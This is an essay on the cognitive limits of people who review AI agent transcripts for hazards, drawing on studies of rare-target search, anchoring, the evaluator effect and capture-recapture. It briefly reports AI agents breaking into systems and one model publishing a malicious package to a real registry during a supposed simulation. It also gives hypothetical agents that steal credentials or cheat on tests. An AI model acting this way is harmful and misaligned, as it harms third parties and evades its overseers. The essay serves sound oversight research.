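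The last of the three is the decline in vigilance over time. In experiments dating back to the 1940s, observers watched for rare signals, such as those on a radar screen, and missed more of them after a long watch. Researchers used to attribute this to falling sensitivity, but some now attribute it to a stricter criterion, as in the prevalence effect. Vigilance still differs from the prevalence effect in that it declines within a session, while the prevalence effect is a difference between sessions with rare and common targets. Unlike a radar signal, which vanishes, a transcript also stays on the screen until the reader moves on.

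### Which remedies work

Telling people whether each answer was right usually makes the prevalence effect worse. Caruso and colleagues found that the shift in criterion was about one standard deviation larger in studies that gave feedback after every answer than in studies that gave none. When targets are rare, nearly all the feedback confirms that "absent" was correct, so people learn to expect no target. Drivers who received no feedback after each clip missed 26.6% of hazards at 4% prevalence and 23.6% at 50%, which is not a significant difference.

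Without feedback, people can make the opposite error. Levari and colleagues had people sort coloured patches into blue and purple. As blue patches became rarer, people began to call ambiguous patches blue. A reviewer who has seen nothing serious for days might likewise flag minor oddities as hazards. Caruso and colleagues note that studies of visual search have not reliably found this reversal.

The prevalence effect can also occur without feedback. Fleck and Mitroff gave people no feedback but told them in advance how rare the targets would be. People without the correction key still missed three times as large a share of targets at 2% prevalence as at 50%. Expectation seems to matter more than feedback. Transcript reviewers seldom learn whether they were right about each run, but they usually know that severe hazards are rare, so the effect probably applies to them too.

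Warnings do not help much either. Kosovicheva and colleagues told half of the drivers in their last experiment about the prevalence effect and asked them to resist it, but this made no significant difference. Forcing people to wait before answering does not eliminate the effect, and showing searchers which parts of a picture they have not yet looked at does not make their search more thorough.

The evidence on whether splitting the material helps is mixed. Kunar and colleagues showed half of each display at a time and found no reduction in the prevalence effect. *Presenting segmented images in a rapid serial visual presentation stream* (2025) reports better accuracy when people see segments of an image in quick succession. Neither result is much evidence on dividing a long transcript between several sittings, which might help for other reasons, such as reducing fatigue.

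A second look by the same person helps with some targets. Li, Hulleman and Wolfe showed people every display of letters twice. When the letters were clearly visible, missing a target the first time did not predict missing it again, so a second look would catch many of the misses. When the letters were faint, people were more likely to miss the same ones twice. A second look would probably also help less with a hazard that the reviewer lacks the knowledge to recognise.

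The most successful remedy is to make targets temporarily common. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven changes in 2007, including slower responses and pairs of searchers. Detection improved only when they used short bursts in which half the displays contained a target and people received feedback, but false alarms also rose. Becker and colleagues repeated this with 102 students. Some had a burst of 50 extra displays halfway through, and others had 50 displays with known targets scattered among the real ones. Both arrangements improved detection of the rare targets, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%.

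However, the benefit did not extend to other kinds of target. In a second experiment, people searched for both Ts and Os. When all the added targets were Ts, people found more of the real Ts but no more of the real Os. Eye tracking in a third experiment showed that this happened because people looked first at letters that resembled the more frequent added target, but did not examine more letters overall. A fourth experiment suggested that the added targets work by making targets seem more common, not through the feedback. Adding known cases of stolen credentials to a set of transcripts, for example, might therefore help reviewers find more real cases without helping them find any other hazard. Adding known cases may also be no better than using a second reviewer. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that it did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image.

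In "similarity search", Taylor and colleagues asked people to pick the item in each display that most resembled the target, rather than to say whether a target was present. The prevalence effect disappeared, and when a target was present people often picked it. But this method produces a candidate from every display, and the great majority of displays contain no target. Gillies and Kosovicheva therefore added a second step, in which people decided whether the item they had picked was really a target, and the prevalence effect returned.

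Transcript reviewers could use the same method by picking the most worrying run in each batch of 20. This would prevent them from passing over everything, but 10,000 transcripts would yield 500 candidates, nearly all of them harmless. Somebody would still have to judge those candidates, and would probably apply the stricter criterion again.

### When pooling votes fails

If one person misses half the targets, having several people vote does not always help. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) shows when voting fails. The study concerns the labelling of images to train AI systems, and participants judged whether a white blood cell was a cancerous type called a blast.

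Epping and colleagues first reanalysed two earlier experiments, in which students knew the proportion of blasts in each block of images and received no feedback during the main task. For each image, they drew seven students' answers at random and took the majority. Voting reduced misses when blasts made up 25% or more of the images. When blasts made up 10%, individuals missed 51.1% of them, and the majority vote missed more.

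Suppose that each person spots a given target with probability *q*, independently of the others. A majority of three people spots it with probability *q*³ + 3*q*²(1 − *q*), which is greater than *q* only if *q* is above one half. Voting therefore raises a detection rate of 70% to 78% but lowers a rate of 40% to 35%, and adding more voters lowers the latter further. When targets are rare, everyone becomes more likely to answer "absent", so their errors don't cancel out.

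This failure is specific to majority rule. If one flag out of three were enough to trigger a closer look, three people who each independently missed 51.1% of targets would together miss only 13%, but there would be more false alarms.

Epping and colleagues then ran a field experiment with 290 people on DiagnosUs, an app whose users compete for small cash prizes by labelling medical images. Two thirds of the images came without feedback, and 20% of these showed blasts. Users received feedback on the other third, which had known answers and determined the prizes. Blasts appeared in 20% of the feedback images for some users and 50% for others. Some users answered yes or no, while others gave a probability with a slider.

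When only 20% of the feedback images were blasts, individuals missed around 35–40% of the blasts in the other images they labelled. Raising the share to 50% reduced misses and increased false alarms, although blasts were just as rare in the other images as before. Feedback has been found to worsen the prevalence effect, but here it reduced misses because it made blasts seem more common than they were.

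Asking for probabilities helped once the answers were pooled. When blasts made up 20% of the feedback, nine pooled yes-or-no answers missed 28% of blasts, while nine averaged probabilities missed far fewer. Someone who thinks there is a 40% chance of a blast has to answer "no" to a yes-or-no question, so their doubt isn't recorded.

The largest improvement came from correcting the probabilities afterwards. The researchers replaced each probability *p* with *f*, using the formula ln(*f*/(1 − *f*)) = *α* ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) + *β*. Here *β* shifts all the probabilities up or down, and *α* makes them more or less extreme. They estimated both numbers from the images with known answers.

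Correcting each person's answers separately raised individuals' misses to 58%, and averaging nine of the corrected answers still left misses at about 55%. But the averages were consistently too low. In one example, about three quarters of the images with an average between 29% and 43% really were blasts. A second correction, applied to the averages, moved many of these images above 50%. Misses fell to about 9%, with false alarms at about 3%. Image classifiers trained on the resulting labels also missed fewer blasts than those trained on any other labels from the same feedback condition.

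Transcript reviewers could easily give probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers, and evaluators could then follow up every transcript rated above a low threshold. The correction would be harder to copy, because Epping and colleagues had 116 different blast images with known answers. Few evaluators have that many confirmed severe hazards, so they would have to rely on seeded cases. A prevalence of 20% is also 400 times that in the example of 5 hazards in 10,000 transcripts.

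### From glances at images to hours of reading

People in Fleck and Mitroff's experiment spent less than three seconds on each display on average, and the road clips lasted a third of a second. A long transcript can take hours to read, so some parts of the prevalence effect probably carry over to reading transcripts better than others.

The stricter criterion probably carries over best, because it does not depend on speed or on searching a crowded picture. DiagnosUs users saw one cell at a time with no time limit, but their answers still changed with the share of blasts in the feedback. A reviewer deciding whether an odd command is an attack or a harmless test makes a similar judgement with similar expectations.

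Early quitting probably affects transcript review too, though in a different form. Someone looking at a picture gets at least a vague impression of all of it, while a reader who stops halfway through a transcript knows nothing about the rest. But reviewers can search for keywords and reread passages, which people in most of these experiments could not do.

Proofreading studies offer some evidence that people overlook rare targets in text. Wolfe, Kosovicheva and Wolfe treat typing errors as rare targets because nearly every word is correct, and they observe that readers want to finish and miss even obvious misspellings. Barach and colleagues reported in 2021, based on eye movements, that satisfaction of search, in which finding one target makes people more likely to miss others, also affects proofreading. Proofreading may be easier than reviewing a transcript, though, because a misspelling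 is visible within a single word, while a hazard in a transcript may be an ordinary command that is dangerous only because of an instruction many pages earlier.

Studies of continuous tasks found similar results to the picture experiments. Beanland and colleagues asked people in a driving simulator to report every bus and motorcycle, and people were slower to detect whichever type was rare on their route. In *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search*, people missed more of the targets defined by orientation when targets defined by colour were more common. Agent transcripts contain many ordinary failures, such as tool errors and abandoned tasks, and a reviewer who records them all may be worse at noticing a rare, dangerous failure.

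None of these experiments measured how often reviewers miss hazards in transcripts, but the road-hazard result can serve as a pessimistic case. If reviewers missed 57% of hazards, as the drivers did at 1% prevalence, their recall would be 43% instead of 70%. In the earlier example of 200 random transcripts, the chance of reporting a hazard would fall from 7% to about 4%, and the upper bound on the hazard rate after a review that found none would rise from 2.1% to 3.5%.

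## How an early hypothesis narrows what reviewers look for

In most of the experiments on rare targets, the researchers decided what people should look for. Reviewers who explore transcripts decide for themselves, but they usually start with some idea. They may have a low score to explain, a colleague's theory about it, or a list of failures from an earlier project. This idea affects which transcripts they open and which passages they read closely. It can help them find a hazard quickly, but it can also cause them to miss other kinds.

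### Anchoring and its relatives

People often call all such effects anchoring, though Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Judgment Under Uncertainty*, used the word for numerical estimates, where people start from a first value and adjust it too little. In the classic experiment, as described in *Studying the Resiliency of the Anchoring Bias to Locus of Control* (Alves et al., 2023), people first said whether the percentage of African nations in the United Nations was higher or lower than a random number, and then estimated the percentage. Their estimates moved towards the random number, although it was irrelevant. A reviewer who has heard that an earlier model cheated in 1% of its runs might likewise estimate a rate close to 1% for a new model.

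Anchoring may also explain why people are too sure of their estimates. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reports that when people give a range that they are 98% sure contains an unknown value, the value falls outside the range 20–50% of the time. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start from a best guess and do not adjust far enough in either direction. Evaluators should therefore be wary of a reviewer's own range for the number of hazards left unfound.

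Availability is the habit of judging an event to be common if examples come easily to mind. Slovic and colleagues found that people thought homicide killed about as many Americans as strokes did, although strokes killed about 11 times as many. They also quote a 1962 study of people living on flood plains, who seemed to treat the floods they had recently experienced as the worst that could happen. Reviewers who have only seen agents cheat on tests could similarly assume that cheating is the worst an agent can do.

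Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that would support an idea and neglect evidence that could refute it. A reviewer who suspects that an agent is refusing tasks might collect refusals and ignore the similar tasks it completed.

People who fixate on a first diagnosis stop looking once they have one adequate explanation, which Shaklee and Fischhoff (1982) call truncated search in *Strategies of information search in causal analysis*. In one of their experiments, students read about everyday events with two or three possible causes, any number of which might have contributed. In one example, Jim was arrested for speeding, and the possible causes were that he liked driving fast, was late or had been framed. The students then chose the one question whose answer would most help to explain the event. Some of them had also read a fact that pointed to one cause, such as that Jim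 owned a sports car. They asked about that cause 78.3% of the time, while students who had not read the fact chose the same questions 43.6% of the time. A later experiment indicated that people were not just leaving the other causes for later.

Stopping the search too early is a particular danger with transcripts, because failed runs usually contain an obvious reason for the failure, such as a tool error, and a reviewer who finds it may not read on. Anthropic's first account of its hacking incidents may be an example. The company initially blamed the open internet connection, which was a real cause, and only later blamed the model's reasoning as well.

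Little of the evidence on exploration concerns numerical anchoring. The fault-tree experiments below mainly concern availability, and the hidden-gorilla experiment concerns attention to an assigned task. Studies of data-analysis software use the word "anchoring" for the influence of an introductory video on how people explore.

### What people forget when a list leaves it out

A fault tree is a diagram that divides a failure into its possible causes, and those into more specific ones. In 1978, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein published an experiment with a fault tree for a car that will not start. The full version had six main branches (the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, the engine, and mischief such as vandalism) and a seventh category, "all other problems". Some students saw this version, and others saw one of two versions that each left out three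 branches. The instructions warned that the main categories "probably don't cover all possibilities". Everyone estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged in each category.

In the figures from Slovic and colleagues, people moved only a small part of the missing branches' share to "other". They would have moved all of it if they had noticed what was missing.

| Who estimated | Branches removed | Share given to "other" | Share needed to cover the missing branches |
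|---|---|---|---|
| 93 students | None | 7.8% | |
| 29 students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| 13 mechanics | None | 6.0% | |
| 16 mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% |

Students who did not see the starting, ignition and mischief branches should have added 39 percentage points to "other", but they added only 6. They gave most of the remaining 33 points to the branches they could see, so the battery's share rose from 26% to 43%. In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also thought starting failures of any kind were less likely.

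The mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience, added about 16 of the 38 points they should have added (41%), compared with 16% for students who saw the same shortened tree. These figures suggest that experience helped somewhat more than Slovic and colleagues imply when they describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive as the students. The difference is uncertain because there were so few mechanics, but *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* also reports that people who knew more about a subject were less biased by missing branches, though they still adjusted too little.

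The right-hand column of the table comes from the estimates of people who saw the full tree, not from the true share of failures. Those people may have given too much weight to the branches they saw, so the experiment does not establish which group was closer to the truth. It does show that people's estimates depend heavily on which causes someone else has chosen to list.

Evaluators often give reviewers a taxonomy of failures, which is similar to the list used in the experiment. If the taxonomy leaves out a type of hazard, reviewers will probably underestimate how much dangerous behaviour falls outside it. They may then judge the agent to be safer overall, and could stop reading too soon. The experiment does not show that reviewers would fail to recognise an unlisted hazard in a transcript, because the students and mechanics made estimates from memory rather than examining cases.

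Psychologists disagree about why people adjust too little. In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested availability, ambiguity and credibility as explanations. If the cause is availability, transcript reviewers don't think of the missing hazards. If it is ambiguity about what each category covers, they may notice a hazard but file it under the nearest listed heading, such as by recording password theft as a "tool-use error". If it is credibility, they assume that whoever wrote the list included everything important. A warning that the list is incomplete might reduce misplaced trust in it, but would not help reviewers think of what is missing.

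### The gorilla in the data

Yanai and Lercher (2020), in *A hypothesis is a liability*, tested whether having a hypothesis could stop people from noticing something obvious in data. They gave students an invented data set with the body mass index and one day's step count for each of 1,786 people. Plotting one against the other produced a picture of a waving gorilla.

The researchers gave some students three hypotheses to test, such as that men and women took different numbers of steps on average, and also asked them whether they could conclude anything else. They asked the other students only what they concluded from the data. Testing the hypotheses did not require a plot, and many of the students who had them never made one.

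| | Found the gorilla | Missed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| With hypotheses | 5 | 14 | 19 |
| Without hypotheses | 9 | 5 | 14 |

In Yanai and Lercher's study, 64% of students without a hypothesis found the gorilla, compared with 26% of students with one, so those without were about 2.4 times as likely to find it. The paper says they were almost five times more likely, but its figure of 4.8 is an odds ratio.

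With only 33 students, even that figure is very uncertain. The psychologists Eric-Jan Wagenmakers and Quentin Gronau reanalysed the results in Bayesian Spectacles' *Redefine Statistical Significance XIX* and found the data about six times as likely if having a hypothesis makes people miss the gorilla as if it has no effect. The ratio fell to about three when they allowed for the possibility that a hypothesis helps people see it. They considered the claim plausible but the evidence modest, and said the effect could be anywhere from tiny to huge. They hoped for a larger experiment, but nobody seems to have published one.

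The comparison also leaves out the 11 of 44 students who did not attempt the exercise or gave up after the first steps. Students with hypotheses were more likely to be left out, although this difference could easily be due to chance.

A gorilla in a scatter plot is much easier to recognise than most hazards in transcripts. The more useful result is that the students with hypotheses often didn't make the plot that would have revealed it. Similarly, an analyst who wants to know how often an agent refuses tasks might run a scanner for refusals and report the count without opening a run. The count could be accurate even if the agent had stolen credentials in one of the runs.

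### What a training video can do

A demonstration of a tool can affect how people use it. In *The Anchoring Effect in Decision-Making with Visual Analytics*, Cho, Wesslen and colleagues (2017) asked 85 people to find and count protests using software that displayed events detected from Twitter posts. The software offered several views of the same information, for example by place and by time. Everyone watched a five-minute training video, then a three-minute video that primed them by emphasising particular information. Using logs of people's activity in the software, the researchers found that the priming affected which views people preferred and the path their analysis took.

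Wesslen, Santhanam and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating Effects of Visual Anchors on Decision-Making*, ran a similar experiment in which 94 people tried to identify Twitter news accounts that spread misinformation. The researchers varied the introductory video and whether people also received strategy hints framed as hypotheses. These changes affected how active, fast and confident people were, but the researchers found an effect on accuracy only in certain circumstances.

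People who explore data in different orders can still reach equally good results if they have time to use every view. For example, someone who starts with the map may find the same protests as someone who starts with the timeline. Transcript reviewers rarely have that much time. If they learn from a demonstration to sort runs by error count, and can read only 200 of 10,000, they may never reach a hazard in a run without errors. Neither experiment measured such misses, so the size of the risk is unknown.

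### Why reviewers still need hypotheses

Felin, Koenderink and colleagues (2021), in *The data-hypothesis relationship*, argue that nobody can explore data without a hypothesis. In their view, data become evidence only when someone has a question that the data could help answer. Physicists detected gravitational waves in 2015 because they knew from theory what to look for, and had built instruments and calculated the expected shape of the signal accordingly. Felin and colleagues compare exploration to fishing, where the choice of net already reflects a guess about what is in the water.

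They also object that the gorilla had nothing to do with the health data, so a student who missed it had not missed a scientific finding. They compare the experiment to a magician's trick, because the researchers hid something, directed attention elsewhere and then revealed it. In their view, people overlook countless things in any scene, and what seems obvious depends on the question they were asked. Radiologists who missed a gorilla in lung scans would presumably have found it if told to look for an animal. *Rationality, perception, and the all-seeing eye* makes the reverse point about the original gorilla film, that viewers looking for the gorilla would presumably have miscounted the passes.

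In their reply, *The data-hypothesis conversation*, Yanai and Lercher (2021) say that they meant to test distraction, and that they used the gorilla only to tell whether students had plotted the data. They also think their critics use the word "hypothesis" too broadly, to cover all background knowledge. They use it only for an idea that someone sets out to test, and they agree that explorers need extensive knowledge to recognise anything as unexpected. Their example is an electrical current in the heart that switched on in an unexpected way. Researchers called it the "funny" current because they had doubts about its origin. Nobody had set out to find it, but researchers had to know how heart currents normally behave to see that it was odd.

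This narrower definition removes much of the disagreement, and both sides' arguments apply to transcripts. Claude Mythos 5 published its malicious package during a hacking exercise that was supposed to be a simulation. A reader who never asked whether the systems were real could have followed every step and seen only an agent doing its task. Knowing that PyPI is a real registry might prompt a reader to ask, but the evidence means little to someone who hasn't considered the question.

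Anthropic's review also shows how quickly people can find a hazard once they know what to look for. Staff identified three break-ins within about a day of starting to look, although some had gone unnoticed for months. The company presumably also searched much harder than before, so this was not a controlled comparison. Still, it seems very unlikely that unguided reading of 141,006 runs would have found them so quickly.

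An early hypothesis speeds up the search for one kind of hazard but makes reviewers less likely to find others. This matters little if the hypothesis covers the only serious hazard in the material, but reviewers rarely know that in advance. They can reduce the risk of missing other hazards by reserving part of their reading time for material unrelated to the hypothesis.

### Seeing patterns that are not there

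Reviewers who read without a hypothesis are prone to a different error, because people are good at finding patterns, even in noise. Yanai and Lercher accept that exploration produces many false leads and say that researchers must test them afterwards.

Researchers could measure how often this happens by having people explore artificial data in which only certain relationships are real and counting how many of their reported discoveries are false.

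False discoveries accumulate because a reviewer makes many comparisons and remembers the striking ones. Suppose a reviewer compares two models on 20 kinds of behaviour, and the models do not differ on any of them. If each comparison has an independent 5% chance of showing a convincing difference by luck, the chance of at least one false discovery is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A reviewer who reads hundreds of transcripts makes far more than 20 comparisons, most of them without noticing, and nobody can correct for comparisons that were not recorded.

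Claims about patterns in an agent's behaviour are much more vulnerable to this error than claims about single events. If a reviewer reports that an agent sent a password to an outside server, a colleague can open the run and check, regardless of how many other transcripts the reviewer read. But three vivid examples are poor evidence that an agent becomes reckless after repeated tool errors. The reviewer would also need to know how often the agent was reckless without such errors, and how often it behaved well after them.

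Reviewers usually guard against this by exploring one part of the collection and testing the resulting ideas on another part that nobody has read. This works well enough for behaviour that occurs in a few per cent of runs, but poorly for very rare hazards. If a collection contains only five cases of a hazard, half of it will contain two or three on average, which is too few to test most claims about when the hazard occurs. For these hazards, reviewers have to rely on examining each case closely.

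### What reviewers can do about it

As a precaution, reviewers can read raw transcripts before they see any summary or scanner result, or consider any theory about the cause. Dubois and colleagues warn that people are often tempted to rush or skip this step. This advice comes from practice rather than an experiment, but the gorilla study lends it some indirect support, because the students who skipped the simplest look at the data missed what was in it.

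Reviewers should choose the runs for this first reading at random, since any other rule would reflect an existing idea about where the problems are. Thirty random transcripts have a 96% chance of including any given behaviour that occurs in a tenth of runs, so a reviewer can notice common failures that the taxonomy leaves out. A sample this small will seldom include a rare hazard, so it is mainly useful for showing the reviewer what ordinary runs look like.

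Reviewers can also make their first pass independently and write down what they found before they talk. Otherwise the first person to suggest an explanation may influence what everyone else looks for. As a rough estimate from the gorilla results, if two students with hypotheses worked separately, each with a 26% chance of finding the gorilla, at least one would find it about 46% of the time, which is still below the 64% for a single student without a hypothesis. Separate reading is therefore of limited use if everyone has already received the same briefing. Evaluators could give reviewers different hypotheses, or give some of them none, but none of the experiments above tested either arrangement on transcripts.

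Adding an "other" category to a taxonomy is the easiest precaution, but the fault-tree experiments are direct evidence that it is not enough. Every version of the tree had such a category, and people still gave it far too small a share. For language-model scanners, Dubois and colleagues suggest requiring the model to explain each case it classifies as "other" so that analysts can spot new patterns. Human reviewers could do the same. Unlike a count of "other" cases, an explanation such as "the agent created an account under a false name" gives the next reader something to search for.

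A longer list would also help, since people in the fault-tree experiment gave causes much more weight when the tree listed them. But no list will include a hazard that nobody has thought of. Evaluators can test how reviewers treat such hazards by planting a few cases of kinds that the taxonomy deliberately omits. If reviewers report most cases of the listed kinds but few of the omitted kinds, the taxonomy may be narrowing their search. The omitted kinds might also be harder to recognise, so evaluators would need to give the same cases to other reviewers who have no taxonomy.

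## How much different reviewers find and what adding reviewers gains

Asking reviewers to read separately is worthwhile only if they notice different things, and there is good evidence that they do. Most of it comes from usability research, the study of how easily people can use a website or program. When competent evaluators list the problems in the same system, their lists differ greatly, which researchers call the evaluator effect.

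### How little reviewers' findings overlap

Jacobsen, Hertzum and John (1998), in *The Evaluator Effect in Usability Tests*, had four evaluators analyse the same four videotaped sessions. Together they found 93 problems, of which only 20% were found by all four evaluators and 46% were found by only one. They agreed more on severe problems, but 22% of those were still found by only one evaluator.

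Experienced reviewers also differ in what they find. Hertzum, Molich and Jacobsen (2014), in *What you get is what you see*, asked 19 experienced professionals to analyse recordings of users. On average, each reported about a third of the problems that their group found, and 40–50% of those that anyone in the group rated critical or serious. Their true recall was probably lower, because these figures leave out problems that nobody reported. They also disagreed about importance. Of the problems that several people reported, 24–30% were rated critical by one person and minor by another. A second reviewer may therefore help with recognising that a hazard matters, which is the last step of finding it, as well as with noticing it.

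Hertzum and Jacobsen reviewed 11 studies in *The evaluator effect* (2003) and found that the average agreement between two evaluators ranged from 5% to 65%. They attribute the disagreement to vague goals, vague procedures and vague criteria for what counts as a problem. Exploratory reviewers of transcripts usually work under all three conditions. Stricter procedures would not eliminate the disagreement, since evaluators still differed substantially when they followed a strict method.

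Agreement here means the number of problems both people found, divided by the number that either found. Sauro collected 33 such figures in *How Large Is the Evaluator Effect in Usability Testing?* and found a median of 27%. The median was 59% when everyone watched the same sessions. Sauro, Atkins and colleagues later added newer results in *Is What You See What You Get?* and put the average for such studies at 48%.

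Agreement gives a rough estimate of recall. If two reviewers each independently find a share *r* of the problems, both find *r*² of them and at least one finds 2*r* − *r*². Dividing the first share by the second gives their agreement, *r*/(2 − *r*), so 48% agreement corresponds to a recall of about 65%, and 27% agreement to about 43%. Problems that nobody can see don't affect agreement, so recall may be lower than these estimates.

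Reviewers who choose their own transcripts will overlap even less. If two people each pick 200 of 10,000 transcripts at random, they will have only about four in common.

Security code review is a closer comparison, because reviewers look for flaws that an attacker could exploit. In an experiment published in 2013, researchers hired 30 developers to review the code of a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. Nobody found all seven, and more experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate or effective. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, which suggests that some found more partly because they needed less evidence to report a flaw.

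### What another reviewer adds

Nielsen and Landauer (1993), in *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems*, give a formula for the share of problems a group will find. Let λ be the probability that one evaluator finds a given problem. If evaluators work independently, all *n* of them miss it with probability (1 − λ)ⁿ, so the group finds a share 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ of the problems. In their data, λ averaged 0.31, so five evaluators would find 84%. Many practitioners came to believe that five test users are usually enough.

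The share of problems that a group of evaluators finds depends heavily on λ, the probability that one evaluator finds a given problem. If λ is 0.02, five evaluators find only 10% of the problems, and it would take about 92 to find 84%.

An average λ can hide problems of this kind. Suppose a set of transcripts contains 95 ordinary faults and 5 hazards, and five reviewers read all of it:

| | Number present | Chance that one reviewer finds each | Expected number found by five |
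|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary faults | 95 | 32.5% | 81.7 |
| Hazards | 5 | 2% | 0.5 |
| All | 100 | 31% on average | 82.2 |

The team would find about 82 of the 100 faults, close to the 84 that the formula predicts from the average. It would have a 60% chance of finding none of the hazards, even though its total would make it look thorough.

In a 2004 study by Law and Hvannberg, 17 independent inspections found 88 usability problems, 41 of them only once. A model in which all problems are equally easy to find implies that the inspectors missed 8 more, and that 11 inspections would be enough to find 80% of the total. A model in which some problems are harder to find than others fits the data better. It implies that the inspectors missed 74, and that finding 80% would take 56 inspections, with a 90% confidence interval from 37 to 165.

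*Finding Usability Problems Through Heuristic Evaluation* (Nielsen, 1992) reports that evaluators were more likely to find a given major usability problem than a given minor one. This pattern may not hold for agents, because a severe usability problem often stops the user, while an agent can do something dangerous and still finish its task without visible trouble. Missing features can also be hard to notice. Evaluators who inspected paper mock-ups had much more difficulty noticing them than those who used a working prototype. A reviewer could similarly overlook that an agent never asked for permission.

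When most of the collection is unread, it is better for a second reviewer to read new transcripts than to reread the first reviewer's. In the earlier example of 5 hazards in 10,000 transcripts, one reviewer with 70% recall who reads 200 at random has a 7% chance of reporting a hazard. A second reviewer who reads the same 200 raises this to about 9% if their misses are independent, while one who reads a different 200 raises it to about 13%. Having both reviewers read the same transcripts makes more sense when a small set is especially likely to contain hazards, or when evaluators want to learn how much their reviewers miss.

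The gain from double reading also depends on following up anything even one reviewer flags, because majority votes can lead to more misses when targets are rare. This follow-up adds work. In Sauro and colleagues' own experiment, four researchers watched 16 recordings and made 119 notes. Merging duplicates left 61 different issues, but the researchers discarded 23 as suggestions or harmless observations, leaving 38 real problems.

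### Exploring compared with following a script

Software testers have compared scripted testing with exploratory testing. In scripted testing, they write test cases in advance, each with steps to follow and an expected result. In exploratory testing, they decide what to try next as they learn how the program behaves.

*Are Test Cases Needed?* (Itkonen and Mäntylä, 2013) repeated a 2007 experiment in which students looked for defects in a text editor, using exploratory testing on one set of features and scripted testing on another. The original experiment limited test sessions to 90 minutes, while the repeat let students take as long as they liked. *An experiment on the effectiveness and efficiency of exploratory testing* (Afzal, Ghazi and colleagues, 2014) used the same editor with 46 students and 24 professionals, and gave both methods 90 minutes in total. The times for scripted testing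 below include writing the test cases.

| Experiment | Hours exploring | Hours with scripts | Defects found per person, exploring | Defects found per person, with scripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 2007 | 1.5 | 8.5 | 7.0 | 6.4 |
| Itkonen and Mäntylä | 4.6 | 19.5 | 5.5 | 6.1 |
| Afzal and colleagues | 1.5 | 1.5 | 8.3 | 1.8 |

The differences in defects found in the first two experiments are not statistically significant. When testers had time to write their scripts, exploratory and scripted testing worked about equally well, but exploration took less than a quarter of the time. When the total time was equal, exploration found over four times as many defects, presumably because the scripted group spent much of its 90 minutes writing scripts.

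The results for severe defects follow the same pattern. In Itkonen and Mäntylä's experiment, students made 112 reports of critical or severe defects while exploring and 119 while using scripts. In Afzal and colleagues' experiment, explorers made 131 such reports and the scripted group made 16. The explorers also made 30 reports of the defects that were hardest to find, which appear only after a combination of three or more inputs, while the scripted group made 2. Exploration did not produce more false reports than scripted testing in any of the experiments, and it produced significantly fewer in the two where all the participants were students.

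In Itkonen and Mäntylä's experiment, students who tested by exploring spent between 1 and 13 hours, but the time they spent had almost no correlation with the number of defects they found (0.03). For students who followed scripts, the correlation was 0.45. The hours are the students' own estimates, and weaker testers may have needed longer, so extra time may still have helped.

An average student found about 11 or 12 of the 48 known defects using both methods, while all 51 students together found 46. Itkonen and Mäntylä cite their earlier finding that several people working under time pressure find more defects than fewer people do in the same total number of hours.

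These experiments are most relevant to ordinary failures because the editor had dozens of defects. Itkonen and Mäntylä warn against applying their results to software with very few defects. They suggest that testers might explore first to find most of the defects, then use more rigorous methods for the rest. Software testers can try a new input whenever something looks odd, but someone reading a finished transcript can't make the agent act again.

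### Estimating what everyone missed

If two reviewers read the same material, evaluators can use the overlap between their findings to estimate how much both missed. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the size of animal populations. They catch some animals, mark and release them, then see how many of the next catch have marks.

Suppose the first reviewer finds *n*₁ problems, the second finds *n*₂, and *m* problems are found by both. The second reviewer caught *m* of the first reviewer's *n*₁ problems, which suggests a recall of *m*/*n*₁. If the second reviewer's recall is the same for all problems, the estimated total number of problems is *n*₂ divided by *m*/*n*₁, or *n*₁*n*₂/*m*.

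Two of the researchers in Sauro and colleagues' experiment found 14 and 17 problems, including 10 that both found. The formula gives 14 × 17/10, or about 24 problems in total. Since the two had found 21 between them, only about 3 should have remained. But all four researchers together found 38, so these two had missed at least 17. The six possible pairs of researchers give estimates from 24 to 46, four of them below 38.

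Software engineers have used capture-recapture since 1992 to estimate how many defects remain in a document or code after inspection, according to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*. Several inspectors read the same material separately, and the project manager uses the estimate to decide whether they should inspect it again. The method underestimates the remaining defects because its assumptions do not fully hold in software development, as Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam explain in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*.

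The first assumption is that all problems are equally easy to find. Suppose the material contains 20 obvious faults, which each reviewer finds 80% of the time, and 20 subtle hazards, which each finds 5% of the time. On average, each of two reviewers finds 17 problems, and about 13 of these are found by both. The formula then gives a total of 22 or 23 instead of 40. The pair will have found about 21, so the manager would think that only one or two remained. About 19 actually remain, nearly all of them hazards.

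This error always makes the estimate too low if both reviewers find the same things easy. If each reviewer has the same chance *p* of finding a particular problem, the formula gives roughly the true total multiplied by (average of *p*)²/(average of *p*²). Whenever *p* varies between problems, the average of *p*² is larger than the square of the average of *p*, so the estimate falls below the true total.

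The second assumption is that the reviewers work independently. If they discuss what they find or start from the same theory, their findings will overlap more and the estimate will be too low. Reviewers who specialise in different things can have so little overlap that the formula overestimates what remains.

More elaborate models help to some extent. *A comprehensive evaluation of capture-recapture models for estimating software defect content* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 2000) recommends one that allows for differences between defects, estimated with a method called the jackknife. In its simplest form, the jackknife adds *f*(*k* − 1)/*k* to the number of problems found, where *k* is the number of reviewers and *f* is the number of problems that only one of them found. For Sauro and colleagues' four researchers, that gives 38 + 18 × 3/4, or about 52. In the example with 20 subtle hazards,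 however, it gives only about 25, because hazards that nobody finds don't appear in the counts. *A Comparison and Integration of Capture-Recapture Models* also warns that even the best model sometimes produces extreme outliers.

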